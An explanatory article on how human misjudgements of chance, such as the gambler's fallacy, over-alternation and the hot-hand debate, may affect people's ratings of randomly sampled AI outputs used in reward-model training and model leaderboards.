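# How Misjudging Chance Affects Human Ratings of Sampled AI Outputs

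## Where chance enters human feedback on AI

A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers to a question, and the software that runs it draws one at random, called a *sampled output*. AI developers pay people, or invite their users, to act as *raters* who score and compare these outputs. The raters' judgements help developers train models and decide which model is better.

People also judge chance poorly. In experiments, they expect random sequences to alternate more often than such sequences do, and many act on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an independent chance outcome becomes less likely just after it occurs. A rater who works through a long series of sampled outputs sees a partly random sequence, so mistaken ideas about chance could affect the ratings. Whether these mistakes can cause harm depends on where the randomness lies and how the developer uses the ratings.

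### How a model draws an answer

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Because the model continues from that text, one early pick can change the rest of the answer.

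The *temperature* setting makes the draws more or less varied. For a token with score zᵢ at temperature T,

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the top token has a 67% chance of selection. At 0.5 its chance rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. At a temperature of 0 the software skips the lottery and takes the top token every time.

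In theory, a temperature of 0 removes chance altogether, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which one model was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The answers differed because a server handles requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on other people's traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. When the experimenters switched to arithmetic routines that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

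Users can't always adjust the temperature, either. A request that sets it on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Raters usually have even less information, since common rating screens show only the answers the software happened to draw, with no sign of the others it might have drawn.

### How ratings become training data and rankings

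The simplest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Raters may also score an answer from 1 to 5. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common method is to show raters two answers and ask which is better and how strongly they prefer it. A typical scale for this has five points, with a tie in the middle, but some early work at Anthropic used eight points, which doesn't allow ties. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only a record of which answer the rater preferred, called a *preference label*.

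Developers use these labels to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Researchers may process raters' judgments heavily before using them to train a model. For a public NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five raters judge most pairs of answers, with no option to call them equal. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, meaning no clear preference, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878 after this filtering, on a scale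 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The filtered labels are much more consistent partly because the filtering removed close calls.

People also use ratings to rank AI models. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site estimates each model's skill from the votes, using a statistical method much like those used to rank chess players, and publishes the scores.

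### Four sources of chance

Any rating reflects the quality of the answer and several accidents besides. The first is which prompt comes up, since a model may look good because the questions suited it. The second is which answer the software draws. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity from probability theory:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt.

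Variance here means the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a perfectly consistent rater approves of 90% of a model's answers to easy prompts and 50% of its answers to hard ones, and half the prompts are easy. Counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, the total variance of a single rating is 0.21. The gap between easy and hard prompts contributes 0.04, and chance in which answer the model gives to each prompt contributes 0.17. If the developer draws four answers to every prompt and averages the ratings, the 0.17 shrinks to about 0.04. The contribution from the prompts stays at 0.04, and only a larger set of prompts would reduce its effect on the model's overall score.

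Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling answers is usually larger than the noise from sampling questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. A computer can score these tests, so the result shows how variable the models are, but not which source of noise would be larger with human raters, who add noise of their own.

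A third source of chance is arrangement, which includes which answer appears on the left or comes first and where the item falls in the rater's session. In the NVIDIA data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may favour what they read last. Raters' separate scores for each response show a similar gap, which fits either explanation because the same people read the responses in the same order. Other evidence suggests that the effect of position is small. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, repeated a random 10% of the pairs with the sides swapped, and human verdicts were consistent more than 90% of the time on average. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, shuffled the sides at random. This stops a preference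 for one position from systematically favouring one model, though the preference still adds noise.

Finally, raters disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. In about 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. This is an extreme case, since a one-line greeting seems to give a rater little to like or dislike, but people are also inconsistent when they choose between full-length answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% (17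 out of 29) where they had called it "slightly" better. With only 29 comparisons, 58.6% can't be distinguished from the 50% expected by chance.

How consistently raters repeat their own ratings depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order, and no second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Similarity is probably easier to rate consistently than preference.

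Averaging many ratings removes much of this error, because independent errors cancel. *LLMAdBench* split its ratings into random halves and estimated preferences from each half separately. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. But a common misunderstanding of chance could produce an error that most raters share. Averaging wouldn't remove that error, and a split-half test couldn't detect it, because both halves would contain it.

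### Labels about a response and labels about a model

A label can describe one text or serve as evidence about the model that produced it, and luck affects these uses very differently. If model A solves a problem 60% of the time and model B solves it 90% of the time, then when one answer is sampled from each, B is right and A is wrong in 36% of comparisons. The reverse happens in 6%, and in the other 58% both are right or both are wrong. A careful rater who prefers right answers to wrong ones will therefore favor the weaker model in about one in seven decisive comparisons, even though each of those labels is correct about the two answers.

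Each of those labels is correct about the two texts it compares. A reward model can learn from a lucky answer by A as well as from any other right answer, because chance only affected which texts were rated. Lambert points out that the winning text doesn't have to be good, only better than the alternative. But a label favoring A's lucky answer is misleading as evidence that A is the better model, and correcting that impression takes many more draws.

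This defence of the response-level label holds only if the rater judges the text itself. If a rater scores an answer higher because the last three were bad and a good one seemed due, the earlier answers have affected a label that should describe one text. A developer who trains on that label cannot tell this from the label alone.

Companies use the same clicks to train models and to compare them. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a May 2025 account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks as an extra reward signal in training. It also describes adding up thumbs and side-by-side choices to compare whole models in trials with a small share of users.

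*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment that shows how luck can affect a model's score on Arena. The same model was entered twice without the site's knowledge. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the gap could only come from differences in the prompts, opponents, answers and voters that each happened to get. The margins of error show that a gap this small could be due to chance, but a ranking alone does not. If a company enters several versions and publishes only the best score, that score will, on average, reflect good luck as well as skill.

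### Streaks in a fair sequence

Two events are *independent* if knowing how one turned out doesn't change the probability of the other. Answers sampled separately from a model for the same prompt are close to independent. Successive answers in one conversation aren't, because each builds on the earlier ones. Answers in a session that groups hard prompts together aren't independent either.

A *streak* is several identical outcomes in a row. The *alternation rate* is the share of steps in a sequence at which the outcome changes. For a fair coin, it averages one half. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) notes that eight flips, which contain seven steps, have 3.5 changes on average. *Serial dependence* is an effect of one judgement on the next. It is positive if the earlier judgement pulls the later one towards it, and negative if it pushes the later one away. Because serial dependence arises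 in the rater's judgements, it can appear even when the outputs are independent.

Streaks are more common than most people suppose. In 20 flips of a fair coin, the chance of getting at least four heads or four tails in a row is about 77%. *Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) gives an easy way to check this. Each flip after the first is labeled S if it matches the one before and D if it differs. Twenty flips give 19 letters, each equally likely to be S or D, and four identical flips in a row appear as three S's in a row.

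The last step is to count the strings that avoid three S's in a row. There are 2 of length one, 4 of length two and 7 of length three. Any longer one must end in D, DS or DSS, so each later count is the sum of the previous three. At length 19, 121,415 of the 524,288 possible strings (23%) avoid three S's in a row, and the other 77% contain the streak. Flying Colours Maths' *Bringing out the big gnus* gets the same figure, 0.768, by another method. The same calculation gives a 46% chance of a streak of five or more, and Real Statistics' *Runs* gives 24% for six or more.

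A rating session can resemble a series of coin flips. Suppose a website randomly chooses which answer goes on the left, and a rater picks the better answer every time, with no ties. The better answer is then equally likely to be on either side, however unequal the two models are. The rater will choose the same side at least four times in a row in 77% of sessions of 20 pairs. Streaks of approval can be even longer when raters give thumbs-up marks. If each of a model's answers has an independent 80% chance of approval, the longest streak of approvals in 20 answers is typically about six, by Schilling's formula.

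These calculated figures describe what a rater will see, but not how the rater will interpret it. Someone who picks the left-hand answer four times in a row may think nothing of it, or may look harder for a reason to pick the right-hand one. Someone who sees six good answers in a row may decide that the model is excellent, or may expect the next answer to be bad. Do raters' wrong expectations about chance change their ratings, and by how much?

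## What people take to be random

Whether raters misread a run of good or bad answers depends partly on what they expect chance to look like. Psychologists have studied this expectation since the early 1950s, using coin flips, playing cards and strings of letters. None of these studies measured ratings of AI outputs, so any conclusion about raters is an inference from them.

The main finding is *over-alternation*, which means that people produce sequences that alternate more than random ones do, and judge such sequences to be the most random. Over-alternation resembles the gambler's fallacy, because someone who thinks tails is due after three heads will tend to write tails. But a person can show one without the other, because the gambler's fallacy is a belief and over-alternation is a pattern in behaviour.

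### Producing and judging sequences

In *The perception of randomness*, Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar (1991) distinguish two kinds of experiment. In a production task, people make up a sequence that looks like a series of coin tosses. In a judgement task, they look at finished sequences and say how random each one seems, or which looks most like coin tosses.

*Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) collected results from studies in which people produced random sequences and studies in which they judged them. In the production studies, people's average alternation rate ranged from 56% to 63%, while a fair coin averages 50%. In the judgement studies, the sequences that people found most random had alternation rates between 57% and 80%, with most close to 60%.

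Switching between heads and tails 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a fair coin, removes many of the longer streaks. After any flip of a fair coin, the chance that the next three flips all match it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. For someone who switches 60% of the time, it is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

A weakness of production tasks is that people may know what a random sequence looks like and still be unable to make one, just as many people can recognise a scene they can't draw. Boredom, finger habits and limited memory could also affect what they type. Judgement tasks avoid most of these problems, so Falk and Konold consider them the better guide to what people think randomness is.

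In Falk's 1975 experiment, 219 people rated how likely it was that sequences of 21 cards in two colours came from a well-shuffled deck. Each sequence had 11 cards of one colour and 10 of the other, and the alternation rate varied from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The average rating peaked at 0.6. Falk and Konold later asked people to rate how likely it was that a fair coin had produced strings of letters. One group of 97 rated strings of 21 letters, and another group of 175 rated strings of 41. Both groups gave the highest ratings to strings with alternation rates of 0.6 and 0.7.

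The table gives the combined results for all 491 people, rescaled so that the lowest average rating is 0 and the highest is 1. The last column gives the entropy of each kind of sequence, a measure of how unpredictable each symbol is to someone who knows the previous symbol and the alternation rate. For an alternation rate of a,

entropy = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

| Alternation rate | Rated randomness | Entropy |
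|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Sequences with alternation rates of 0.3 and 0.7 have the same entropy, yet people rate their randomness at 0.41 and 1.00 respectively. A fair coin is as likely to change on 6 of 20 steps as on 14 (3.7% each). People therefore find a somewhat streaky sequence suspicious and accept an equally unusual one that alternates too much. Their judgments are partly right, since they rate a typical coin sequence fairly high, at 0.83, and recognise that perfect alternation is not random.

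These are averages, and individuals differ a great deal. In most studies, a minority prefer sequences with too few alternations. A few people give every sequence the same rating because they correctly reason that any exact string of 21 flips is as likely as any other.

The questions in experiments on perceived randomness can be ambiguous. Ayton, Hunt and Wright (1989), in *Psychological conceptions of randomness*, argue that the tasks psychologists set are logically problematic, which makes it hard to call the responses biased. "How likely is it that a coin produced this?" could mean how often a coin gives this exact string, how often it gives a string of this general kind, or whether the source was a coin at all. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, treat judgements of randomness as judgements about the source. On that reading, suspicion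 of streaks can be sensible. A fair coin gives eight heads in a row once in 256 attempts on average, while a two-headed coin always does, so eight heads are good reason to suspect a two-headed coin if such coins are at all common.

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to set a task with right and wrong answers. Lopes and Oden (1987), in *Distinguishing Between Random and Nonrandom Events*, showed people strings and asked whether a random process had generated each one. Half the strings came from a process equivalent to a fair coin, and the rest came from a process that favoured either repetition or alternation. People were worse at detecting the process that favoured alternation, because they took frequent changes as a sign of randomness and long streaks as a sign of its absence. They did better when the experimenters described the nonrandom process or told them after each string whether they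 were right. People with statistical training did better overall but showed the same pattern of errors.

Many mistakes on such a task are unavoidable. In *Why Are People Bad At Randomness*, Williams and Griffiths (2013) argue that people perform poorly partly because random sequences provide only weak evidence that they are random. For example, a string that changes on 12 of its 20 steps is only about 1.5 times as likely to come from a source that alternates 60% of the time as from a fair coin, so even a perfect judge would often be wrong. But weak evidence doesn't by itself explain why people miss too much alternation more often than too much repetition.

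### Why people might expect too much alternation

The best-known explanation is *representativeness*, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1972. On this account, people think a sequence is likely if it resembles the process that produced it. A coin gives half heads and half tails in the long run, in no regular order, so people expect every short stretch to be balanced and irregular. Tversky and Kahneman called this expectation a belief in the law of small numbers. It leads to the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a tail after three heads because a tail would begin to restore the balance.

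*Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences* (Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley, 2018) describes one of the original studies. Participants estimated how many families with six children in a city had boys and girls in a given order. They thought BGBBBB was much rarer than GBGBBG, which has equal numbers of each. They also thought BBBGGG was rarer than GBGBBG, although both contain three boys and three girls. Their estimates therefore depended on the order as well as the balance, even though all three sequences are equally likely if boys and girls are.

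Falk and Konold object that representativeness does little more than redescribe the bias. It implies that people will prefer too many alternations, but not how many, because it doesn't specify how short a stretch people expect to be balanced, or how closely. Another complaint is that psychologists have used the same principle to explain both the gambler's fallacy and its opposite, the hot-hand belief.

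Falk and Konold propose that people try to find a short description of a sequence and call it random when they fail. They measure the difficulty of finding one with a score. Each unbroken stretch of one symbol counts as 1 and each stretch of alternation counts as 2, and they divide the sequence to make the total as low as possible. XXXOOOXOXO scores 4, with 1 for XXX, 1 for OOO and 2 for XOXO. Alternation counts for more because the unit that repeats is two symbols long.

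To test this idea, Falk and Konold had 80 people memorise the 21-letter strings and recorded how long each string took. Strings with alternation rates of 0.6 and 0.7 took longest, even though they are slightly more predictable than strings with a rate of 0.5. Across the ten alternation rates, rated randomness had a correlation of 0.94 with average memorising time but only 0.63 with entropy. These figures compare group averages, which usually correlate much more strongly than individual responses do. The results are also consistent with representativeness, as Falk and Konold acknowledge, because strings that are balanced and irregular throughout are also the hardest to memorise. The score also ignores the length of a streak. Gronchi, Raglianti and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling the Overalternating Bias with an Asymmetric Entropy Measure*, point out that XXXOOXO would still score 4 if it opened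 with eleven X's instead of three, although the longer streak is much stronger evidence of a pattern.

*Human Inferences about Sequences* (Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene, 2016) offers a different explanation, based on how people learn. It proposes that the brain constantly estimates how often each item follows each other item, giving recent items more weight. In the version of the model fitted to a set of brain recordings, an item lost half its weight after about 11 more items. Repetition is easier to learn than alternation in this model. The sequence XXXXXXX contains six steps, all showing what follows an X. XYXYXYX also contains six steps, but three show what follows an X and three show what follows a Y. The learner therefore makes firmer predictions during a streak of repeats than during an equally long stretch of alternation. As a result, the sequences that are least predictable under the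 model alternate slightly more than half the time.

Simpler models don't reproduce this result. If a model tracks only how often the sequence alternates, an alternation rate of exactly one half is the least predictable, while if it tracks only how often each symbol occurs, perfect alternation is. But the more complex model explains the gambler's fallacy less well than it explains why streaks stand out. After several X's it predicts another X, and people press a button faster when a streak continues than when it breaks. Someone who bets against a streak is predicting the opposite, so the bet must have another cause.

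### Why HHHT turns up more often than HHHH

Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, offer a more charitable explanation. They argue that people's expectations fairly reflect the random sequences they have seen, given that those sequences were short and people can keep only a few outcomes in mind at once.

Their argument depends on the fact that two sequences of coin flips can be equally likely in four flips but not equally likely to appear in a longer run. HHHH and HHHT each have a probability of 1 in 16 in any given four flips, but in 20 flips, HHHH appears at least once about 48% of the time and HHHT about 75% of the time.

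HHHH and HHHT each appear 17/16 = 1.0625 times on average in 20 flips, because the flips contain 17 sets of four consecutive flips and each set has a 1 in 16 chance of matching a given pattern. But HHHH can overlap with itself, so five heads in a row contain it twice and six contain it three times, whereas HHHT can't overlap with itself because its only tail is at the end. HHHH therefore appears in clusters with long gaps between them, while the appearances of HHHT are spread more evenly.

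Even in five coin flips, a person is more likely to see HHHT at least once than HHHH, although both patterns appear equally often across the 32 possible sequences. HHHT appears four times, in four different sequences (HHHTH, HHHTT, HHHHT and THHHT). HHHH also appears four times, but in only three sequences (HHHHH, HHHHT and THHHH), because HHHHH contains it twice.

Heads and tails are still equally likely after three heads, so when HHH first appears, the next flip is as likely to complete HHHH as HHHT. A tail completes HHHT, and HHHH can then appear only after a new streak of four heads. A head completes HHHH, and HHHT will follow as soon as the streak ends, unless the flips run out first.

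A person who has watched many short sequences of coin flips will have seen more of them with HHHT than with HHHH, and could easily conclude that a tail usually follows three heads. In *Why three heads are a better bet than four*, Hahn and Warren (2010) replied to critics that they had argued only that the gambler's fallacy is a less gross error than it first appears. Card games could encourage the same mistake, because when cards are dealt without being put back, a black card does become more likely after several red ones.

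### Testing the limited-experience account

If Hahn and Warren are right, people's sequences should look more accurate when they are judged by what a person would notice in a short sequence. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 12 students watched a sequence of 600 random 0s and 1s, then produced 600 of their own in blocks of 20. The students were biased by the usual measure, since streaks of four identical digits appeared an average of about 0.7 times per block instead of the 1.06 expected by chance. But when the researchers counted how many blocks contained each four-digit pattern at least once, the results closely matched those of a random process, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 16 patterns.

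The second experiment, in which 72 people produced sequences both before and after watching the random one, had similar results. Warren and colleagues modelled their behaviour as picking each digit at random except after three identical digits, when the model may favour a switch. The best-fitting model switched after three identical digits about 76% of the time before people saw the random sequence and about 62% of the time afterwards.

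Warren and colleagues show that the size of the bias depends on how it is measured, and they conclude that it is misleading to treat people's sense of randomness simply as a failing. But the human sequences are missing mainly long streaks, which appear as blocks with many overlapping streaks of four. Counting only whether a pattern appeared at least once hides that shortage, and a rater would be most likely to notice long streaks.

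Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, varied how people experienced random coin flips. They first asked 118 people to produce 200 coin flips and to rate ten sequences for randomness. Everyone then watched the same 200 random flips, split by group into two blocks of 100, 20 blocks of 10 or 40 blocks of 5, with a pause of about a second between blocks. Finally, everyone produced and rated sequences again.

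At the start, people switched about 60% of the time, and their streaks of three typically ended twice as often as they continued to a fourth. If they had switched 60% of the time regardless of what came before, the ratio would have been only 1.5 to 1, so they seem to have become more inclined to switch as a streak grew.

After watching the random flips in blocks of 100, people produced 0.77 continued streaks for every one that ended, up from 0.42. Both their alternation rate and the rate they judged most random fell towards one half. Blocks of 10 also had a clear effect. Blocks of 5 had no significant effect on either task, although that group had seen the same flips. Hahn and Warren's account predicts this difference, because people can't see long streaks in short blocks. An explanation based only on how hard a sequence is to describe does not predict it.

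Reimers and colleagues found evidence against the account. They asked 149 people to estimate the chance that a given pattern would appear at least once in a longer series of flips, such as 20 flips for a pattern of four. Under the account, people should have learned this chance from their limited experience, and it was also the correct answer here. Yet they rated HHHT as less likely to appear than HHTH, although it is slightly more likely. The balance of heads and tails, the alternation rate and Falk and Konold's difficulty score together explained 98% of the variation in average ratings of the four-flip patterns. Adding the true probability made the statistical model worse. A second experiment gave similar results, even though its 151 participants earned a cent each time a pattern they had chosen appeared.

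These results are compatible if experience shapes people's general sense of how streaky chance is without teaching them how often particular patterns occur. Reimers and colleagues allow that people may rely on balance and irregularity because these rules of thumb roughly fit what they have seen. But the experiments count against the stronger claim that people's judgements closely track the statistics of short sequences.

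The explanations may also apply to different questions. Gronchi and Sloman (2021), in *Regular and random judgements are not two sides of the same coin*, showed 40 students pairs of eight-letter strings. Half had to pick the string that a random process had produced, and half the string that a regular process had produced. When one string was simple and the other complex, both groups made the expected choice almost 90% of the time. But students looking for the regular string took longer when the strings were more complex, as if they were trying to describe each one. Students looking for the random string answered quickly regardless of complexity, which suggests that they compared each string with a mental picture of randomness.

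The study had only 20 students in each group, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, raters who read the same answers may reason differently depending on whether they wonder if the model has a consistent fault or if its answers are just varying by chance.

### What a coin-flip test would reveal about a rater

Farmer and colleagues' results suggest that a developer couldn't identify the raters most likely to believe the gambler's fallacy by asking them to write down a series of imaginary coin flips and seeing who alternates most. At the end of their experiment, they asked people how they would bet after a fair coin had landed heads five times in a row, and which result was most likely on the next flip. Eighty per cent said they would bet on tails, but only a quarter of those people said that tails was more likely. The other three quarters said that heads and tails were equally likely,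 so about 60% of all the participants would have bet on tails while stating the correct odds.

The people who said that tails was more likely had not alternated significantly more, or cut streaks short significantly more often, than the others in the sequences they produced at the start. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 3.4 to 1 for the alternation rate and 4.2 to 1 for streaks. This is moderate evidence, and it doesn't exclude a small difference, particularly as only about a fifth of the participants stated the belief. Some participants may also have changed their minds, because they produced the sequences before watching the 200 random flips and answered the questions afterwards.

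Other research also casts doubt on whether one test can identify who will commit the gambler's fallacy. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) reports that the fallacy occurs reliably, but only in a subset of observers. Some studies in Falk and Konold's review found moderate correlations between the same people's results on different randomness tasks, while others found low correlations or none. If a test with an imaginary coin doesn't reliably predict how someone will judge a printed sequence of heads and tails, it is unlikely to predict how they will compare two essays.

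Asking raters about their beliefs wouldn't solve the problem either, because people who know the right odds may still act on the feeling that tails is due. Heads and tails are equally likely to win, so even a faint feeling can decide the bet. A rater who sees no difference in quality between two answers might let a similar feeling decide which side to choose. To find out whether this happens, a developer would have to examine the rater's verdicts in the order they were given, since neither an imaginary coin nor a questionnaire would show it.

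## Is belief in streaks a mistake? The hot-hand debate

The gambler's fallacy is an error when the source is a fair coin, because the flips are independent. The *hot-hand belief*, that success is more likely after a streak of successes, is harder to judge. The name comes from basketball, where players and fans say that someone who keeps scoring has a "hot hand". Unlike a coin, a player can get tired, lose concentration or gain confidence, so shots might really come in streaks.

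For about 30 years most psychologists and economists considered the hot hand an illusion. Then two economists, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo, found a mistake in the calculation behind that conclusion. It is easy to make the same mistake with any short record of successes and failures, including a rater's.

### The Cornell experiment

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky published the original study in 1985. They asked 100 basketball fans to imagine a player who makes 50% of shots. On average, the fans expected this player to make 61% of shots just after a hit and 42% just after a miss (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019, *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*). The researchers then looked for such a difference in professional games, free throws and their own experiment.

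The experiment matters most, because a player who is scoring in a game may face closer defenders or try harder shots. Twenty-six members of Cornell University's men's and women's teams each took about 100 shots from a distance at which they would make about half, changing position after every shot. The researchers compared each player's success rate after three or more hits in a row with the rate after three or more misses in a row.

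The players made an average of 49% of their shots after three hits and 45% after three misses, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky called belief in the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They thought people were mistaking the ordinary streaks of a random sequence for a hot hand. This explanation fits the evidence on over-alternation, since people who find ordinary streaks surprising will look for a cause.

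### A bias in three coin flips

The Cornell analysis assumed that a steady shooter would, on average, have the same measured success rate after hits as after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved this false for any finite sequence and named the error *streak selection bias*.

Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show this. For each possible sequence, the table lists the flips that immediately follow a head and the share of those flips that are heads.

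| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely. Two of them contain no flip after a head, so they have no share to average. The average over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

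or about 42%, although the coin is fair.

Four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads, so heads follow heads half the time. The figure drops to 5/12 because the calculation gives every sequence equal weight, however many flips it contributes. HHT and HHH contribute two flips each, and three of those four flips are heads. The other four sequences contribute one flip each, and only one of those flips is heads. Averaging by sequence therefore gives each flip in HHT and HHH half as much weight as a flip in the other sequences, which understates the share of heads.

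The same thing happens in longer sequences. A head after a head adds the next flip to the list, whereas a tail ends the streak. Heads therefore tend to come from sequences with long lists, where each flip counts for less. The effect is stronger with streaks of three, because a tail keeps the next three flips off the list. HHHH appears in clusters and HHHT does not for a closely related reason.

A smaller part of the bias arises because the heads in a streak are no longer among the remaining flips, as Miller and Sanjurjo explain in their *Supplement to "Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?"* (2018). If 100 flips include exactly 50 heads and three of those heads form the streak, only 47 of the other 97 flips, or 48.5%, are heads.

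For streaks of one, Miller and Sanjurjo's formula for the expected share of successes just after a success, in n trials that each succeed with probability p, simplifies to

[np − 1 + (1 − p)ⁿ] / [(n − 1)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹)].

For a fair coin, the expected share of heads among flips that follow a head is 41.7% in a sequence of three flips, 47.4% in 20 and 49.5% in 100. The bias shrinks as the sequence gets longer but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is only 35%.

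Miller and Sanjurjo show how this could cost someone money. A seller offers a $5 ticket on four flips of a fair coin. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If the share is exactly half, or no flip follows a head, the seller flips four more times. The ticket is worth only $4, though it looks fair, because four of the ten equally likely sequences that settle the bet win and six lose.

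The bias may also help sustain the gambler's fallacy. Someone who remembers many short sequences of coin flips, and gives each equal weight, will recall that heads followed heads less than half the time. That person would be wrong to conclude from these accurate memories that tails is more likely after heads.

### Correcting the basketball data

A steady 50% shooter who takes 100 shots will, on average, have a recorded hit rate 8 percentage points lower after three hits in a row than after three misses in a row. The Cornell players' hit rate was 4 points higher after three hits than after three misses, which is 12 points above the average for a steady shooter.

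Miller and Sanjurjo then calculated a separate correction for each player, based on that player's success rate and number of shots. The correction was largest for short records. For one man who took only 50 shots, it raised the gap from +7 points to +24. One woman never took a shot after three straight hits, so she had no gap to correct. Among the other 25 players, the average gap rose from +3 points to +13, with a standard error of 4.7, and 19 of the 25 shot better after hits than after misses. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) was 12 points above the median one in the 2015–16 season.

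Miller and Sanjurjo checked the result with a *permutation test*, which shuffles the order of a player's hits and misses and calculates the gap for each new order. The test needs no correction because every shuffled record has the same number of hits as the real one, and the shuffled gaps already include the bias. If the real gap is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the order of the shots probably wasn't random. The test results were consistent with the corrected figures. Five players had individually significant gaps, when chance alone would produce one or two.

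They also applied the correction to other controlled shooting studies.

| Shooters | Shots each | Corrected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell players | about 100 | +13 |
| Olympic players | 40 | +18 |
| 33 players in the NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | +8 |
| 6 former college players | 540 | +7 |
| 8 semi-professional players | 900 or more | +4 |

All the gaps are positive, but they are smallest for the players who took the most shots. The figure for the Olympic players is the least reliable. Their measured gap was −2 points, and it becomes positive only after a 20-point correction that assumes a success rate of 50%. Miller and Sanjurjo had to work from published averages because the original researchers declined to share their data.

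Miller and Sanjurjo believe the true effects are larger than these estimates. If players switch between a normal state and a hot one, some streaks of three hits will happen by luck in the normal state. Mixing those lucky streaks with real ones makes the measured gap smaller than the difference between the two states.

### The dispute over the correction

The blog post *New Study of NBA 3-PT Contest Heats Up Hot-Hand Debates* (2015) described a broad consensus by August 2015 that Miller and Sanjurjo were right about the bias, but the size of the hot hand was still in dispute.

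Ritzwoller and Romano, two statisticians at Stanford, later found that the evidence for streaks in the Cornell data came largely from one man, identified as Shooter 109. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and made the next 16 in a row. Only about one in 10,000 random shuffles of his record looked as streaky. That is hard to dismiss as luck even with 26 players to choose from, so at least one player's shooting wasn't like a series of coin flips.

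The evidence for the other players is much weaker. Ritzwoller and Romano ran eight tests on the whole group, combining four streak lengths with two measures of streakiness. Four of the tests gave significant results. When they removed Shooter 109, the only significant result came from comparing shots after three hits with shots after three misses, the test that Miller and Sanjurjo emphasise. Miller and Sanjurjo's main result therefore doesn't depend entirely on Shooter 109, but it does depend on the choice of test.

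The experiments were also too small to measure a modest hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano considered a case in which half the players are streaky, with a success rate that rises by 3.8 percentage points after three hits in a row and falls by the same amount after three misses in a row. They chose 3.8 because it is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA players' shooting percentages, and they regard the case as a generous upper limit on realistic streakiness.

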